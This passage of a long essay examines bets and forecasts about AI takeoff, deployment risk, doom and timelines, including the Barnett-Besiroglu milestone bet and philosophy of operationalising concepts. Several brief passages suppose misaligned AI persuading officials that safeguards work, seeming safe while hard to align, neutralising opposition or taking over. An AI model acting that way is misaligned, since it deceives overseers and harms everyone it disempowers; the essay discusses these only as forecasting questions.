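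An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive to replace most workers, but a single copy might be enough to control a political faction. Speeding up the whole economy requires companies to design products, test them and build factories, while a misaligned AI might only have to persuade officials that existing safeguards work and that the few people asking for more are paranoid. Rival powers might also keep their best AI secret, so it never affects the market.

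Kokotajlo uses a historical parallel to show how a point of no return could come before economic growth speeds up. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and it would have been very hard for anyone else to reverse this. World economic growth didn't really pick up until around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on the analogy, and accepts that the point of no return might instead come at the same time as faster growth or years after it.

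He also describes two scenarios in which Christiano's measure gives the wrong answer. In the first, weaker AI systems are very profitable, small accidents have alarmed everyone, and many groups are close to the frontier. But new technology takes years to spread, so annual growth jumps from 3% to 300% after the point of no return, and the takeoff counts as fast even though the world had plenty of warning. In the second, a government takes over the country's computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI soon neutralises its opposition but is too expensive to transform the economy quickly. Output therefore doubles over four years before it doubles in one, and the takeoff counts as slow despite there being little warning.

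Kokotajlo would rather define a slow takeoff by conditions before the point of no return. These include whether smaller failures give warning, whether people are alarmed, whether the relevant AI systems are varied, whether several groups are at the frontier, and whether the world has already become strange. He admits that this definition isn't precise enough to settle a bet, but he would rather try to sharpen it than adopt a precise definition that leaves out what matters.

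One objection is that there are many more ways for AI to be useful than to take over, so we should see some extra economic growth before a takeover. Kokotajlo replies that faster growth might require AI to do about 30% of human tasks, and by then it might also be able to do enough to take over. Nobody has evidence that would settle whether the growth would come first.

Christiano's definition can still help test his view against that of Yudkowsky, who expects ordinary growth until a sudden end. A four-year doubling of output would count strongly against Yudkowsky. A takeoff without one beforehand would count less strongly against Christiano, because regulation or slow adoption could have kept gradual progress out of the output figures.

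### Recent growth bets and other measures of takeoff

In 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano failed to find a workable bet on growth, but in August 2026 five other people agreed on one within three days. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if, by the end of 2033, real American output per head in any quarter is at least 15% above its highest level up to a year earlier. The bet is a good one for them if they think this is more than 20% likely.

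The terms deal with several ways the figures could mislead. The bettors measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. They count only humans in the population, in case statisticians ever include AI systems. If the first estimate falls between 14.5% and 15.5%, they will wait for the government's third estimate.

The bet is clear, but it's about whether and when growth will accelerate, not how smoothly. At 15% a year, output doubles in about five years, so MacAskill's side could win during the intermediate period that Christiano predicts, but it could also win if growth jumped straight from 3% to 300%. If AI killed everyone by 2033 without first raising output, Moll and Ho would win under the terms as written.

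Caplan describes a looser approach in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*. Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, expects AI to change the economy drastically but doesn't know whether for better or worse. He wins $5,000 if, in any year up to 2044, world output is plausibly at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Growth of 3% a year would multiply output by only 1.8 over 20 years.

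Output counts "conceptually, as opposed to officially", so Caplan will include goods that official figures miss, such as anything that independent AI systems build in space for their own purposes. This deals with some of the measurement problems, but Caplan, who is a party to the bet, has to decide what is plausible. The bet also treats a boom and a collapse as the same outcome. If Karnofsky wins, people who disagree about whether AI is dangerous will still have to check which of the two happened.

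Other measures depend on what AI could do, not on its effect on the economy. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* measures takeoff from the first AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022. The end point is AGI, which Open Philanthropy's version of the framework defines as AI that could readily perform all cognitive tasks. Factories and regulators can't delay this measure, because it doesn't require anyone to use the AI. But a judge would have to estimate how much work AI could take over if companies tried, which is what people who disagree about AI already dispute.

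Another possibility is to measure how much AI speeds up AI research. This fits the dispute well, since Christiano described takeoff in terms of research speed. People could bet on how long AI takes to go from doubling the pace of research to multiplying it by ten. AI companies can use their own models immediately, so slow adoption would affect this measure less than it affects economic growth.

Nobody can observe how fast a company would have progressed without AI. METR measured AI's effect on programmers' speed by randomly allowing AI on some tasks and forbidding it on others, but a company is unlikely to do the same with its whole research programme for a year. Faster coding also might not speed up research by the same amount if researchers then spend more time waiting for computers to run experiments. A bettor would need access to the company's records and a judge who could work out what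 was slowing its research.

### Catastrophe if developers deploy

Many people who expect catastrophe from advanced AI also hope that nobody will deploy it. They predict only that catastrophe will follow if developers go ahead. A conditional forecast expresses this as the probability of one event if another happens. In a conditional bet, everyone gets their money back if the condition isn't met.

Both the condition and the outcome need definitions. The Manifold market *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying* uses the moment when advanced AI systems receive a larger share of world output than human workers do. If some humans are still alive within 24 months of that moment, the market is about whether Yudkowsky will admit he was wrong. This makes deployment measurable, but the condition would never be met if AI killed everyone before automating most of the economy. Humans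 could also survive for two years but still lose control of their future.

Better wording wouldn't let a conditional bet separate correlation from causation. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, points out that conditional markets have the same weaknesses as observational studies, in which researchers don't assign people to treatments. According to a later essay, *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, people with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But they are also thinner, richer and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D has at most a small effect. Similarly, a conditional bet can estimate how often catastrophe goes with deployment, which may be very different from how much risk deployment creates.

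Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. Developers have some evidence of which it is, so they deploy in 90% of easy worlds and 30% of hard ones. Where they deploy, catastrophe follows in 2% of easy worlds and 60% of hard ones. The table shows what happens in 1,000 such worlds.

| | Worlds | Developers deploy | Catastrophe follows | Catastrophe if developers always deployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
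| Alignment is easy | 500 | 450 | 9 | 10 |
| Alignment is hard | 500 | 150 | 90 | 300 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 | 99 | 310 |

The bet stands only in the 600 worlds where developers deploy, and catastrophe follows in 99 of them. A ticket that pays $100 for a catastrophe should therefore cost $16.50, implying a risk of 16.5%. But if developers deployed regardless of what they knew, the risk would be 31%. The market price is lower because alignment is easy in three quarters of the worlds where developers deploy.

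Both figures are correct, but they are useful for different purposes. A person who knows only that a cautious developer has decided to deploy should put the risk at 16.5%. A government considering ordering developers to deploy, or rewarding them so heavily that they ignore their own doubts, should use 31%. If it relied on the market price, it would underestimate the risk by almost half. Ana and Ben could agree on every number in the table and still argue, because one had the first figure in mind and the other had the second.

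The ticket price can also overstate the risk. If developers deployed in 30% of easy worlds and 90% of hard ones, perhaps because systems that are hard to align are also good at seeming safe, the ticket should cost $45.50, even though the risk from deploying regardless would still be 31%.

None of this undermines the measurements of how informative a question is, because we need only correlation to work out how much an event should change our minds. The conditional questions that McCaslin and colleagues posted on Metaculus, which pair extinction with each of four possible warning signs, can serve this purpose, but a government can't use them to learn whether preventing one of those events would make extinction less likely.

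A government could not fix the problem by promising to follow the market, for example by allowing deployment only if the price implied a low enough risk. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* uses a coin to show why. Suppose you think a bent coin has a 40% chance of landing heads, and someone sells a ticket that pays $1 for heads. They will flip the coin only if other people's bids push the price above 50 cents, and will otherwise refund your money. You should offer more than 40 cents, because the flip is more likely to go ahead if other bidders have found evidence that the coin favours heads. The essay also proves that, in a market that cancels bets when the price is too low, no payout scheme would always make people bid what they believe.

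The economist Robin Hanson, who proposed governing by such markets, replied that prices will reflect whichever estimate wins the most bets, and that decision makers should use the same estimate. His reply is more persuasive when decision makers know no more than the traders. Hanson warned in 2013 that prices can be badly distorted when decision makers have private information. That warning applies to AI developers, who know far more about their unreleased systems than outside traders do.

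A reliable solution is to make some decisions at random, as doctors do in a clinical trial, but nobody is likely to decide at random whether to deploy a potentially catastrophic AI.

### Who collects if the world ends

A straightforward bet on extinction, such as a ticket that pays $100 if everyone dies, is worthless even to someone who is sure it will happen, because no one would be left to collect.

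Caplan and Yudkowsky tried to get around this by having the optimist pay first. Caplan (2017) gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI hadn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface then, or if someone deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world.

The terms amount to a loan that Yudkowsky doesn't have to repay if the world ends. Let *q* be the chance that it ends in time and *r* the interest rate after inflation. If Yudkowsky cares only about the money, the bet breaks even for him when

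100 × (1 + *r*)¹³ = 200 × (1 − *q*)

At an interest rate of 2%, *q* is about 35%, so he should accept only if he thinks the world is more likely than that to end. The threshold is 50% at an interest rate of 0% and falls to zero at 5.5%. Caplan said he mainly saw the deal as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. In the comments, the economist Scott Sumner asked how it differed from any other loan, since borrowers wouldn't repay a mortgage if the world ended either. Sumner accepted that the deal had a point if two prominent people wanted to put their predictions on record.

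Yudkowsky's credence is even harder to infer. He explained below Caplan's post that he had recently lost two large bets while Caplan kept winning his, so he had asked Caplan to bet on the world's survival, partly as a joke about putting Caplan's luck to good use. He stressed that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view about what would happen. The bet also covers only the years to 2030. *You can't really bet on doom* gives the example of someone who bets on a collapse between 2028 and 2030, loses, and then sees the world end in 2032.

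Nine years later, Caplan (2026) announced a similar bet with Greg Colbourn in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*. Caplan paid Colbourn $250 and will receive $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to the same date. The loan lasts less than four years, so at 2% interest Colbourn should accept only if he thinks the chance of the world ending by then is above about 46%. This is stronger evidence of pessimism than Yudkowsky's bet, although $250 is a small enough sum that Colbourn might accept losing it for the publicity.

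Critics objected in 2026 that prepayment doesn't solve the problem. If the world is about to end, the pessimist may get little use from the money in the short time left. If the pessimist does spend it, the optimist has less reason to expect repayment. And if the pessimist sets aside enough to repay double, the bet ties up more money than it provided. One suggested remedy gives the loser an extra year after the deadline to earn the money, but the optimist would still have to trust someone who had saved nothing.

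The objection is strongest for large bets, because most people could find $200 without saving for it. It also assumes that the pessimist wants the money for personal enjoyment. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes an earlier bet in which the optimist sent the €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. Colbourn must pay back €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if he or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027. Campaign money could be very useful before a catastrophe, but someone who valued €10,000 for the campaign now above €20,000 later might take the bet without thinking a catastrophe very likely. Accepting the bet would then be weaker evidence of their credence.

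Another proposal is to bet on laws that would make survival more likely, such as a moratorium on new data centres, so that winners can expect to live to spend the money. But this also distorts prices. Suppose Ana gives a moratorium a 30% chance and thinks money will be worth only half as much to her without one, because she will probably have less time to use it. She should be willing to pay up to $46 for a ticket that pays $100 if the moratorium passes, so reading that price as a probability would greatly overstate her confidence that it will pass.

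*You can't really bet on doom* recommends betting on intermediate events, because a person who gets many of these right will be more convincing about their other predictions. Winners of these bets can collect their money, but FRI's results suggest that the outcomes would provide little evidence about catastrophe.

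## Does putting a claim into resolvable terms sharpen it or replace it?

Everyone who has tried to put alignment, takeoff or catastrophe into resolvable terms has had to leave something out. Defenders of the betting norm can accept this, because any exact version of a vague claim loses something and may still be an improvement. Critics reply that the exact version is about something else. Philosophers and psychologists were having this argument about concepts such as length, warmth and hunger decades before anyone bet on AI.

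### Defining a concept by its measurement

The physicist Percy Bridgman took the case for exactness about as far as it can go. At Harvard he created pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before, and the existing gauges all broke down, so he had to find a new way to measure pressure. In a 1927 book he wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations", and by operations he mostly meant measurements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) traces how this remark grew into a general doctrine.

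Bridgman modeled his approach on Einstein's treatment of simultaneity. Physicists had long assumed that two distant events could happen at the same time, and Einstein noticed that this has no fixed meaning until someone specifies how to check it. Bridgman thought earlier physicists would have noticed this too if they had asked how to measure simultaneity. Asking for resolution criteria can expose a similar problem. Two people may argue at length about whether AI will "soon be dangerous" before either notices that they haven't agreed on what would count as "soon" or "dangerous".

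Taken strictly, though, the doctrine requires a separate concept for each way of measuring. Bridgman held that the distance to a goalpost, measured with a ruler, and the distance to a star, worked out by complicated reasoning about light, are two concepts and strictly need two names. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that science would break up into endless separate concepts, when one of its aims is a simple and unified account. Physicists also use concepts that nobody can measure directly, such as the stress inside a solid body.

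A more important objection for bets is that if a measurement defines a concept, nobody can ask whether it measures that concept well. Critics worry that a developer could train a system for exactly the four tests in the Metaculus question. That worry makes sense only if "general AI" means more than passing those tests, because otherwise any system that passed would be general AI by definition.

By the mid-twentieth century most philosophers had given up operationalism. Bridgman conceded in 1938 that his famous sentence went too far when taken out of context, and later complained that he had created a Frankenstein. Psychologists kept a milder version. Edward Tolman, who studied rats, used the time since an animal's last meal to track its hunger, without denying that hunger is a feeling. Later psychologists treated such definitions as tools they could revise as they learned more.

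### Replacing a concept on purpose

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap accepted that an exact concept differs from the vague one it replaces, and in 1950 he set out what makes a replacement good. He called this kind of replacement explication. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he called the old concept the explicandum and the new one the explicatum.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, explains his four criteria for replacing an old concept with a new one. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to do the same job in the context that matters. It should be exact, with clear rules for its use. It should be fruitful, which for Carnap mostly meant helping people state general laws. If several candidates do well on these three criteria, people should choose the simplest.

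Temperature is a good replacement for "warmer" as judged by touch. Things that feel warmer usually have a higher temperature, a thermometer gives a definite answer, and physicists can use temperature in simple laws about gases. Carnap also allowed a new concept to exclude clear cases of the old one. People once counted whales as fish, but biologists stopped because a category without whales was more useful to them.

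Carnap's four criteria are all matters of degree, and no replacement is the only correct one, so we shouldn't expect a yes or no answer to whether a bet captures a claim. Carnap also wanted people to clarify beforehand, with examples, which use of the old concept they meant to replace. For example, an exact definition of "true" for sentences doesn't cover the use of the word in "true friend".

Brun (2016) distinguishes explication, which re-engineers a concept to advance a theory, from making a term more exact for purely practical reasons. Resolution criteria often make terms more exact partly for practical reasons. Bettors may choose a threshold of 80% because the judge needs a number, though nothing special happens at 80%.

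### The charge of changing the subject

In 1963 the philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that to replace a puzzling everyday concept with a scientific one is "to change the subject", not to solve the puzzle. He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to a man who says with a sigh that he wishes he understood the human heart.

*On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy* (Pinder, 2018) reconstructs the argument with a plate that feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Nothing can be both warm and cold, and there seems to be no reason to say that only one of them is wrong, so the plate seems to be neither. If they talk about temperature instead, the puzzle never arises, because a thermometer can show that one of them has misjudged the plate. But they still don't know where the original argument went wrong or why it was convincing.

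Carnap answered that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for many purposes but too crude for some. When a bacteriologist cuts very thin slices with a microtome instead, nobody accuses them of avoiding the question of how to use a pocketknife properly. The philosopher Patrick Maher pointed out that this comparison misses Strawson's point, because Strawson's philosopher wants to understand the everyday concept, while the bacteriologist never wanted to know about pocketknives.

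Carnap's answer works better in AI disputes than in philosophy. People who argue about whether dangerous AI is near mostly want to know what will happen, and few of them are puzzled by the word "dangerous", so they should welcome more precise terms. But his answer assumes that the precise terms still address the same question, and people often disagree about whether a bet does.

Pinder also shows that Strawson's objection depends on whether people stop using the old concept. If they keep it alongside the exact version, they can establish something about the exact version and then argue, from the similarity between the two, that it probably also holds for the original. For betting, this means the bettors have to return to the original dispute once the bet is settled and ask what they can infer about it from the result.

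Strawson also thought that when an exact concept stays close to an everyday one, most of the clarification comes from explaining how the two are related, and the exact concept only helps. Christiano gave such an explanation when he wrote down how far an olympiad gold medal would move his views on takeoff. If bettors don't do this, their readers have to guess how the result of the bet bears on the original claim.

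### When a test measures what it is meant to

Psychologists have the same difficulty whenever they test for something they can't observe. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) discuss how a researcher can establish construct validity, which means showing that a test measures a quality, such as anxiety, for which no available measure is fully adequate. For example, a theorist who thinks of hunger as the body's need for food won't be satisfied with time since feeding as a measure, because it ignores how much energy the animal has used.

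They imagine a test whose scores have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation.) That correlation is enough for a psychologist who only wants to predict sweating. A psychologist who says the test measures proneness to anxiety also has to deal with other explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition. The anxiety claim would be stronger if the scores also correlated with acquaintances' ratings of how tense each student is, and with how badly a student thinks after painful electric shocks. It would also help if the scores were almost unrelated to social class or career plans, since ambition probably is related to them.

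The case for a test therefore rests on a network of connections between the quality and what people can observe, and people with different networks in mind can't rely on the same validation. Suppose one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean only open attacks on others, while another also includes repressed hostility. Cronbach and Meehl point out that evidence convincing the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the first that it doesn't.

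AI researchers are often in this position. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that the term "AGI" creates an illusion of consensus among people who mean very different things by it. The paper also notes that researchers dispute whether benchmarks for "language understanding" actually measure it.

People can come to trust a rough proxy over time. The thermometer first seemed credible because its readings roughly agreed with touch. Later, people found that different observers got the same reading, that samples of one material always melted at nearly the same temperature, and that a theory about unseen particles could explain why. Today we would trust the thermometer over our fingers. People could come to trust a benchmark in the same way if its scores kept agreeing with other signs of the ability it is supposed to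 measure.

### Seven milestones

A post on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, gave AI a more than 30% chance of reaching "extremely dangerous levels of capability" within three to seven years, and urged the leaders of the effective altruism movement to sound the alarm. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu thought this was greatly overstated and might lead to hasty action. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, from April 2022, they offered to bet up to $1,000 that at most one of seven milestones would occur by the start of 2026.

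| Milestone | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| Exam questions (the MMLU benchmark) | Over 80% in every one of 57 subjects |
| A very large training run | Over 10³⁰ operations, or hardware worth $1 billion at cloud prices, spent on a single model |
| Competition mathematics (the MATH benchmark) | Over 90%, without a calculator or running any code |
| Programming (the APPS benchmark) | Over 80% of the competition-level problems at the first attempt, passing every test case |
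| International Mathematical Olympiad | A gold medal, on Christiano's terms |
| A dishwashing robot | Washes dishes, unloads an ordinary dishwasher and stacks a cabinet at close to human speed, with errors in under 1% of tests |
| Tesla's self-driving system | Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles, counting those that a human driver prevented |

They offered even odds on this version, and wanted three-to-one odds in their favour on a second version with a deadline at the start of 2030. Tomás B. took the 2026 bet, with $500 on each side. Nathan Helm-Burger, who also challenged Samo Burja, took the 2030 bet, risking $1,500 to win $500.

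A list of seven milestones gives the sceptics many ways to lose. If the milestones were independent and equally likely, two or more would happen about half the time even if each had only a 23% chance. They aren't independent, since a better language model would help with several at once, so this is only a rough guide. But someone can think each milestone unlikely and still be wrong to bet that fewer than two will happen.

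### What readers objected to

Several readers said the odds didn't contradict the post. Helm-Burger's side of the 2030 bet makes sense only for someone who thinks two or more milestones are over 75% likely by then, but the post claimed little more than a 30% chance of dangerous AI.

Suppose Ana agrees with the post and gives dangerous AI a 30% chance by 2030. She puts the chance of at least two milestones happening at 95% if dangerous AI arrives and 60% if it doesn't. Her overall chance is 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 60 = 70.5%, so she should turn down the bet even though she believes the post. Ben gives dangerous AI only a 2% chance, but he expects AI to pass benchmarks quickly and puts the chance of at least two milestones at 80% whether or not dangerous AI arrives. He should accept the bet, siding with the people he disagrees with.

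The real bettors were in a similar position. Barnett wrote that he would probably lose the 2030 bet, but he took it because at those odds he needed to win only a quarter of the time to break even. He must therefore have put the probability of two or more milestones between 50% and 75%, a range that includes Ana's 70.5%. He and someone like Ana could have agreed about the milestones and still disagreed about the danger.

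Barnett replied that the milestones fall well short of AGI, so anyone who gives dangerous AI a 30% chance should give the milestones a much higher one. He also pointed to the 2026 version of the bet, which was at even odds. This is a fair answer to a reader who thinks the milestones are nearly certain to come early if AI is moving fast. But the post's range ran to 2029, and someone who expected dangerous AI in 2028 might not expect two milestones by the end of 2025.

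Other readers questioned the list itself. One remarked that an AI could become a dictator in every country without being able to wash dishes. Barnett said he would be baffled if AGI could be imminent while we still lacked all of good self-driving cars, dishwashing robots and AI that does well on mathematics problems. The original post's author, who had by then retracted the post, was imagining an AI that is superb at software engineering but little better than existing systems at making sense of the physical world. The author thought that only two of the seven milestones, the exam questions and the programming problems, were likely to be met in that scenario, and possibly the two mathematics milestones as well.

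The two sides resemble the psychologists who disagree about aggressiveness. Barnett tied AGI to driving and housework, so if AI could do neither, he took that as evidence that AGI was far away. The post's author made no such connection, and could have seen robots still failing at housework in 2030 without becoming any less worried. The ban on calculators raises a similar problem. It makes the mathematics benchmark a better test of reasoning, but as one reader observed, a dangerous AI could use a calculator.

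Barnett defended benchmarks partly because people with different views of takeoff could accept them. Someone who expects a sudden takeoff may predict no economic effects beforehand, but will usually still expect AI to do well on benchmarks first. This is a good reason to choose benchmarks, given that Yudkowsky and Christiano had failed to find a bet on growth. But if people who expect a sudden takeoff and people who expect a gradual one both predict good benchmark results, those results may not help anyone choose between the two views.

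He also denied that betting at even odds on such milestones meant he secretly expected AGI soon. He saw a huge gap between doing well on a few benchmarks and transforming the economy. AI had been beating benchmarks since 2012, and each time researchers had replaced the old one with a slightly harder one. He told those who wanted better terms that good bets about AI timelines are very hard to write, and invited them to try.

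One reader worried mainly about how people were treating the bet. The post had many upvotes, and the reader feared that people were taking it as an argument against short timelines, though it contained no argument. The reader also saw a large gap between "AGI won't come before 2030" and "leaders shouldn't sound the alarm", since the right response to a danger depends on more than its date. Barnett replied that he had meant the post only as a bet, and that people would make fewer bets if each one had to come with hours of written argument. At a moderator's suggestion, he had already dropped the title's reference to what the movement's leaders should do.

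### How the sceptics lost

In June 2022, less than three months after the offer, Google announced that its Minerva model had solved about half of the problems in the MATH benchmark. The previous best score was 6.9%. Barnett lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 one.

Barnett also downloaded the problems and read them, which he had not done before betting. He had relied on descriptions of the benchmark as a collection of hard competition questions, but found that a large share needed little more than putting numbers into a formula. The earlier record belonged to a version of GPT-2, an old and small model, so the low score was weak evidence of what newer models could do. He concluded that the benchmark was surprisingly easy, not that language models were surprisingly good at mathematics.

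A reader objected that if existing models had had this ability all along, Barnett should have moved his timelines much more. Cronbach and Meehl describe the same dilemma. When two tests of one quality don't agree as expected, a researcher can't tell from the disagreement alone whether the problem is one of the tests or the idea behind them. Barnett blamed the test, while the reader thought Barnett's view of AI was wrong.

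OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. It averaged 86.4% on the exam questions, and readers began to ask whether Barnett had lost that milestone. The terms required more than 80% in each of the 57 subjects, and an overall average doesn't show that. Someone else suggested that a planned British supercomputer costing £900 million would meet the condition on training runs, and Barnett answered that the money had to be spent on training a single model. He said he was thinking of paying early because he didn't look forward to years of people declaring victory. He conceded on 16 March. Besiroglu conceded on 23 December, two years before the deadline.

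In his retrospective, Barnett found poor reasoning behind almost every prediction and was surprised that more people hadn't taken the bet. The exam questions have four possible answers, so guessing alone scores 25%, and he no longer thought 80% showed much competence, though a reader replied that ordinary people score only about 35%. The computing used in the largest training runs had been doubling every six months, and another three and a half years of that would have met the second condition. On the programming benchmark, a program could pass all the tests without being correct. Most people drive well over 100,000 miles in their lives, so he had set a lower bar for Tesla than he realised. Only the dishwashing robot still looked to him like a sound prediction.

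About three years after the offer, a reader found that AI had met the benchmark and mathematics conditions but not the robot or Tesla conditions, roughly as the original post's author had expected. The two unmet conditions were the ones that readers had said AI could become dangerous without first meeting.

### The bet by Carnap's criteria

The offer sets out its terms precisely. It names a source for each milestone, rules out results from models that had seen the test questions in training, and adjusts the cost of training runs for inflation and falling prices. If the bettors disagreed about the robot, they would email the lead researcher and ask. But the rules didn't make the answers certain. After both men had conceded, readers were still discussing whether models had trained on problems from MATH. Some models had done worse on altered versions of the problems, but changing the numbers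 can also make a problem harder, and nobody had checked how much worse people would do on the altered versions.

The offer isn't simple. It includes seven milestones, two deadlines and a blog post on how long people take to load a dishwasher, and Barnett later found mistakes in his drafting, including the wrong year for the inflation adjustment. But Carnap ranked simplicity last among his criteria, so the offer's complexity counts for little against it.

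The offer to bet is weakest on similarity. The post was about dangerous AI and what to do about it, but the offer was about progress on a list of tasks. A system could complete most of these tasks without being dangerous, and a dangerous system might never attempt some of them. Carnap allowed large differences when they bring a benefit, as when zoologists stopped counting whales as fish, so whether the change was justified depends on what people learned from the bet.

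The strongest evidence for the defenders of betting in Barnett's case is how much he learned. He had committed himself to particular numbers, so he found out within a year that he had misjudged them, and he went back to see why. Someone who had written only that AGI was a long way off would not have had that reason to re-examine their view.

Barnett also changed his timelines. In *Updating my AI timelines*, from December 2022, he gave a median date of 2047 for transformative AI and thought the most likely date was around 2035. He dated its arrival to the first year in which world output grows by more than 30% from its previous peak, or to an event of similar importance. In March 2023 he wrote that over two years his median for AI that "radically transforms the human condition" had moved from about 2070 to 2047, and that his median for AGI, if that meant only very high scores on college exams,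 had moved from about 2030 to 2025.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to the bet. *Updating my AI timelines* gives several reasons, but losing milestones is not one of them. Using ChatGPT had convinced Barnett that language models were closer to reliable reasoning than he had believed. A forecasting model he built gave a median of 2037. He had come to expect larger training budgets and shorter delays from regulation, and he gave some weight to almost everyone else shortening their timelines too. When Minerva's result came out, he had said that it brought his date for AGI forward by only a few years. The bet probably made him pay closer attention, but most of what changed his mind came from elsewhere.

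One reader thought Barnett should have gone further. The reader argued that the bet had tested the hypothesis of dangerous AI within three to seven years, and that Barnett should now believe it because the sceptics had lost so early. Ana's figures show why this doesn't follow. Learning that at least two milestones had happened would raise her probability from 30% to 28.5/70.5, or about 40%, while learning that at most one had happened would have lowered it to about 5%. With numbers like these, Barnett's loss is only modest evidence for short timelines, even though a win would have been strong evidence against them. Losing years ahead of the deadline should count for somewhat more, but Ana would need to have said beforehand how much.

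Barnett replied to this reader that people mean different things by AGI, and that very impressive software could exist for years before it transformed human life, because regulation or a war might delay its effects. Carnap wanted people to make this kind of clarification before choosing an exact version of a term, but Barnett made it eleven months after the offer. If he and Besiroglu had opened with it, readers would have known that the bet concerned the weaker kind of AGI, and the complaint that the bet didn't contradict the post would have been much easier to settle.

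None of the seven milestones concerns alignment. In a late 2025 essay, both men still rejected the case for doom. Stubbornness could explain this, but so could the content of the bet. Someone who thinks alignment is manageable has little reason to change their mind when a model does better at mathematics than expected. Helm-Burger had written from the start that he wasn't betting on AI improving itself out of control by the deadline, only on frightening progress towards it.

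People who weren't party to the bet have been less careful. The reader who looked back after three years concluded that the original post had been right and the pushback wrong, and added that those who disagreed with it had lost their bets. But those bets were about the pace of progress. Besides making a forecast, the post had called for an alarm, a call its author withdrew within days because it had no clear goal, and nobody had bet on whether an alarm would help.

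## Is a theory that yields no near-term bet empty?

After losing their own bet, Barnett and Besiroglu complained that the other side offered nothing to bet on. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) responded to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published that year. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if developers keep using anything like today's training methods, AI will end up with preferences very unlike ours, and that once it is more powerful than people, it will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

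Barnett and colleagues want the prediction of a hostile superintelligence to follow from a theory that has some support from existing AI. They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask for evidence that such a superintelligence already exists. But they call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions about superintelligent AI and none about earlier systems. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it.

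They also object that Yudkowsky and Soares make their theory fit whatever happens. The two had written about alignment long before language models appeared, and did not predict that AI this good with language would be easy to make friendly. When it turned out to be friendly, Yudkowsky and Soares said their theory had always allowed for this.

However, Barnett and colleagues also make a complaint that fits badly with these. They say the theory would most naturally predict visible plotting to kill everyone, yet the millions of people who use AI every day rarely, if ever, catch it doing this. If so, the theory is falsifiable and has done badly. But if it predicts plotting only once an AI could succeed, the lack of plots so far is little evidence against it. S.K. took this second view in a point-by-point reply to the essay on a forum, arguing that no known model could take over, so none would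 gain by trying.

The alignment researcher Alex Turner had made a similar charge in a 2023 discussion, *How do you feel about LessWrong these days*. He had tried and failed to work out a bet with Soares, and he thought little of the olympiad bet. He concluded that Yudkowsky's alignment ideas didn't constrain what Yudkowsky expected to see from moment to moment. Turner contrasted this with his experience of shard theory, an account of how training shapes an AI's values that he had helped to develop. He abandoned it immediately after seeing one experimental result, and took it up again only when he realised that he had read the data backwards.

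### Predicting the outcome without the path

One reader replied to Turner that Yudkowsky, as the reader understood him, thinks the eventual outcome is easier to predict than the steps leading to it. Someone who knew physics could have predicted that people would one day send a probe to the Moon without knowing when, or what rockets would be able to do in five years. Yudkowsky could likewise be confident about where AI is heading without claiming special insight into next year's models. Turner replied that this supported his point, since it meant Yudkowsky had no near-term predictions to offer.

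Outcomes can be easier to predict than paths. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute has an even chance of decaying in the next minute, but its chance of surviving an hour is 1/2⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion. An amateur who plays a top chess program can't predict its moves but can be sure of losing.

In both examples, though, people have tested the theory behind the forecast many times. Physicists measure a half-life by watching large numbers of atoms, and the chess program has beaten plenty of other players. In the comments on *OpenAI could help X-risk by wagering itself*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn gave the example of someone who predicts that an asteroid will destroy the Earth. We would want this person to say where in the sky to look for it before everyone moved into underground bunkers, but nobody would expect them to know its colour. It is reasonable to demand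 the predictions that a theory's own mechanism implies, such as the positions implied by a theory of orbits.

The equivalent for AI is harder to identify. When someone put the chess example to Barnett in an earlier exchange, he asked why we should picture all of humanity on one side of the board and all AI on the other. He also asked whether the AI would want to win, and whether winning meant killing everyone or merely ending up with more resources. The chess player's confidence depends on the rules of chess, which settle such questions.

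Another reader offered a more modest argument from what is physically possible. Birds showed that flight was possible, so Leonardo da Vinci could guess that people would fly centuries before anyone knew how. Human brains show that intelligence is possible, and it would be odd if they had reached its upper limit. Barnett accepted that superintelligent AI is possible and could be dangerous, but he didn't think this justified putting the chance of doom this century above 80%. He has a good point, because Leonardo had reason to think that people would fly one day but no basis for predicting whether the first passengers would survive.

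### Betting against a portfolio

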